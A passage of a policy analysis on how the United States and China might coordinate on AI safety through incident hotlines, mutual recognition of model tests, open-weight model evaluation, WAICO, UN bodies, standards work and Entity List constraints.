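CNCERT is the best candidate for the technical desk. It already handles network emergencies, and its link to the CAC would help it reach AI companies. He Lifeng's staff or the Foreign Ministry could run a parallel political line for incidents that might cause a diplomatic crisis. Chinese leaders could set this up fairly soon because they would not first have to decide which institution is responsible for evaluating frontier models. The arrangement would work less well for a biological incident.

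Having a hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel between technical staff might be more reliable in a crisis, especially if they had already used it for minor incidents and regular drills.

Each side would also have reasons to withhold warnings, because a warning about a model can reveal how a government monitors networks or which software flaws it knows about. The channel would probably work best when both countries faced the same criminals, and worst when one government suspected the other of an attack.

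### Recognizing each other's tests

Under the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described, each side could ignore what it heard. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed that countries explore mutual recognition, which would go further. The CAC might accept a CAISI result about an American model without repeating the test, and American officials might do the same for a Chinese laboratory's result.

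Neither China nor the United States is ready to recognize the other's decisions based on AI safety tests. TC260 has published no pass marks for weapons misuse or loss of control. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, so a Chinese laboratory could not learn what to measure. Neither government has to act on a bad result for severe risks, so neither yet has a decision for the other to recognize.

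Access to models is another obstacle. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system itself. Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive American technology, while people in Beijing are suspicious of American companies' closeness to US security agencies.

Open-weight models offer a way around this problem, because CAISI and a Chinese institute could download the same published model, run the same test separately and compare results without sharing anything secret. If their scores differed, engineers could check whether the cause was the prompts, the tools given to the model or the grading. The two institutions could begin with harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for a cyberattack.

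China would not need a new agency for such an exercise. Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could run the tests, and TC260 could record the agreed method. Formal recognition would have to come from the CAC, or whichever body decides on release. China already takes part in international arrangements for ordinary laboratory tests, in which auditors check laboratories against common standards so that other countries can accept their certificates. Those standards can stay in use for years, but a test of AI hacking ability may be out of date within months.

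### Agreements or action at home?

Sheehan believes that, for now, the most important steps on AI safety will be those each country takes at home. He expects some light coordination but doubts that either government will accept a restriction because the other has promised to do the same. He still considers talks useful for explaining new risks and sharing testing methods.

The Chinese institutions with expertise in AI safety lack the authority to act on it, so if Xi Jinping promised to stop dangerous open-weight releases, officials could not yet carry out the promise. A domestic rule that closed this gap would reduce the danger to Americans even without an international agreement. Likewise, closing the gap left by voluntary testing in the United States would reduce the danger to people in China.

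Competition also limits what the US and Chinese governments will promise. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a means of competing, which makes forceful joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Other analysts in the report thought modest steps were possible.

Asia Society is more hopeful about the talks themselves, which it thinks could push China to concentrate its testing in a few stronger institutes. Recent history gives this some support. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Sheehan reports that foreign experts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists used this to press their government, which eventually opted for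 CnAISDA.

Outside pressure produced a new Chinese institution within months, but it gave China a representative abroad without changing any institution's powers at home. The 2026 dialogue could have the same result. Chinese leaders could send He Lifeng with a different group of experts for each subject and never name an evaluator, which is close to what they have done so far.

Practical work would be harder to manage this way. An incident desk needs the same staff every week, and a joint test needs a laboratory with a budget and permission to share results. If the two sides did begin such work, the institute that carried it out would gain experience and contacts that its rivals lacked. Leaders might later find it convenient to give that institute formal authority. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years.

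Some former US officials value the talks for a different reason, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They argue that Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit does not depend on China naming an evaluator, but it may make Chinese security officials less willing to let their best testers attend.

### Who represented China at the AI summits

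China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST, to the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Accounts conflict on who represented China at the Paris summit in February 2025. Asia Society says it was a MOST vice minister, while Sheehan names Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees MIIT.

Sheehan is right that Zhang led the delegation. Zhang attended as Xi's special representative, so he outranked any vice minister in it. Asia Society's account could still be accurate if a Ministry of Science and Technology official went with him.

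China sent a science official to the British summit and the vice premier for industry to the Paris meeting. Protocol and the subject of the meetings explain this change better than a transfer of responsibility for AI safety does. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed they had received a last-minute invitation to the British summit, whereas France invited them early and at leader level. The Paris meeting also put less emphasis on safety.

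### WAICO and the United Nations

China prefers to discuss global AI rules in the United Nations and bodies it has helped to design. The most ambitious of these is WAICO, the planned world AI organization, which Xi promoted at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Asia Society still called it "proposed" in mid-2026. China accepted WAICO's founding treaty under its own law in November, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved the agreement.

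That approval does not show whether the treaty is in force or how many governments have joined. Entry into force depends on the treaty's terms and on the other signatories. The United States is unlikely to have joined. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the APEC meeting in November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

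WAICO would not fill the gap in China's domestic system. It could organize training, share test methods or help poorer countries assess the models they use. But an international secretariat in Shanghai could not order a Chinese company to delay a release unless Chinese law gave it that power, which is very unlikely. If members wanted WAICO to evaluate models, China would have to choose a domestic institute to take part.

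The United States has its own preferred groups for coordinating on AI. In mid-November, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Yicai reported that spokesperson Mao Ning answered that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles on AI.

The UN includes both countries but has little power over either. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI risks. Two months later, the UN and the government of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reported that Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to call for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Such a framework would need national bodies to supply test results and carry out decisions, and China would have to decide which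 of its agencies would do this.

Countries that use Chinese models may press China to say who tested them. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI noted in November that governments can gain AI capabilities by deploying or adapting open-weight models instead of building their own. Many of the available models are Chinese. A government that uses one in its hospitals or tax office has a direct interest in knowing who tested it, and Chinese diplomats would find the question harder to dismiss from such a government than from the United States.

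### Safety institutes, standards and experts

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not among its ten founding members. CnAISDA appeared three months later. Singapore is a member of the network and has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, so its experts could carry methods between the network and China.

International standards are a slower way to coordinate, but China has a clear lead agency for them. On 24 November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees China's standards authority, said China was drafting an international guideline on generative AI risks with several other countries. Xinhua calls it the first international standard proposed for governing generative AI. Officials named two risks, deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. The guideline could give companies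 in different countries common procedures, but a laboratory would need something much more specific to measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Experts have gone further than governments in naming dangers. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two senior computer scientists at Tsinghua, have signed statements on red lines for AI with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have been held in Britain, Beijing and Venice. Asia Society regards Concordia AI as the most active link between the two countries' safety specialists.

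Track 1.5 meetings bring together officials and outside experts. In August 2026 the Party's International Department and the US-based Asia Society held one in Beijing with about 40 participants. AI was one of the subjects, alongside trade, health care and food security, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

Participants in these meetings can test ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, but they cannot commit an agency to anything. Their influence in China depends on personal access. Xue Lan, for example, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and advises the Foreign Ministry. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation to the official dialogue, since he knows AI safety and has experience at the UN.

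### American entity listings

BAAI has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which Asia Society thinks would make its participation in the dialogue awkward. The Commerce Department also listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.AI would be useful in any discussion of how to release open-weight models safely because it has worked with Concordia AI on their risks.

Despite the listings, American researchers can discuss published papers with BAAI and download Z.AI's public models. But they would usually need a licence to share unpublished test software or technical data covered by US export rules. University and company lawyers may advise against contact even where the law allows it. Working closely with a listed institute would also be politically difficult for CAISI, which belongs to the department that maintains the list.

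The two governments could avoid part of the problem by starting with institutes that are not listed, or the Commerce Department could license a specific joint test. It set a precedent for a narrow exception in 2022, when it exempted some technology exchanges with listed organizations for work on standards. Chinese officials might still object to letting Washington decide which Chinese testers could attend.
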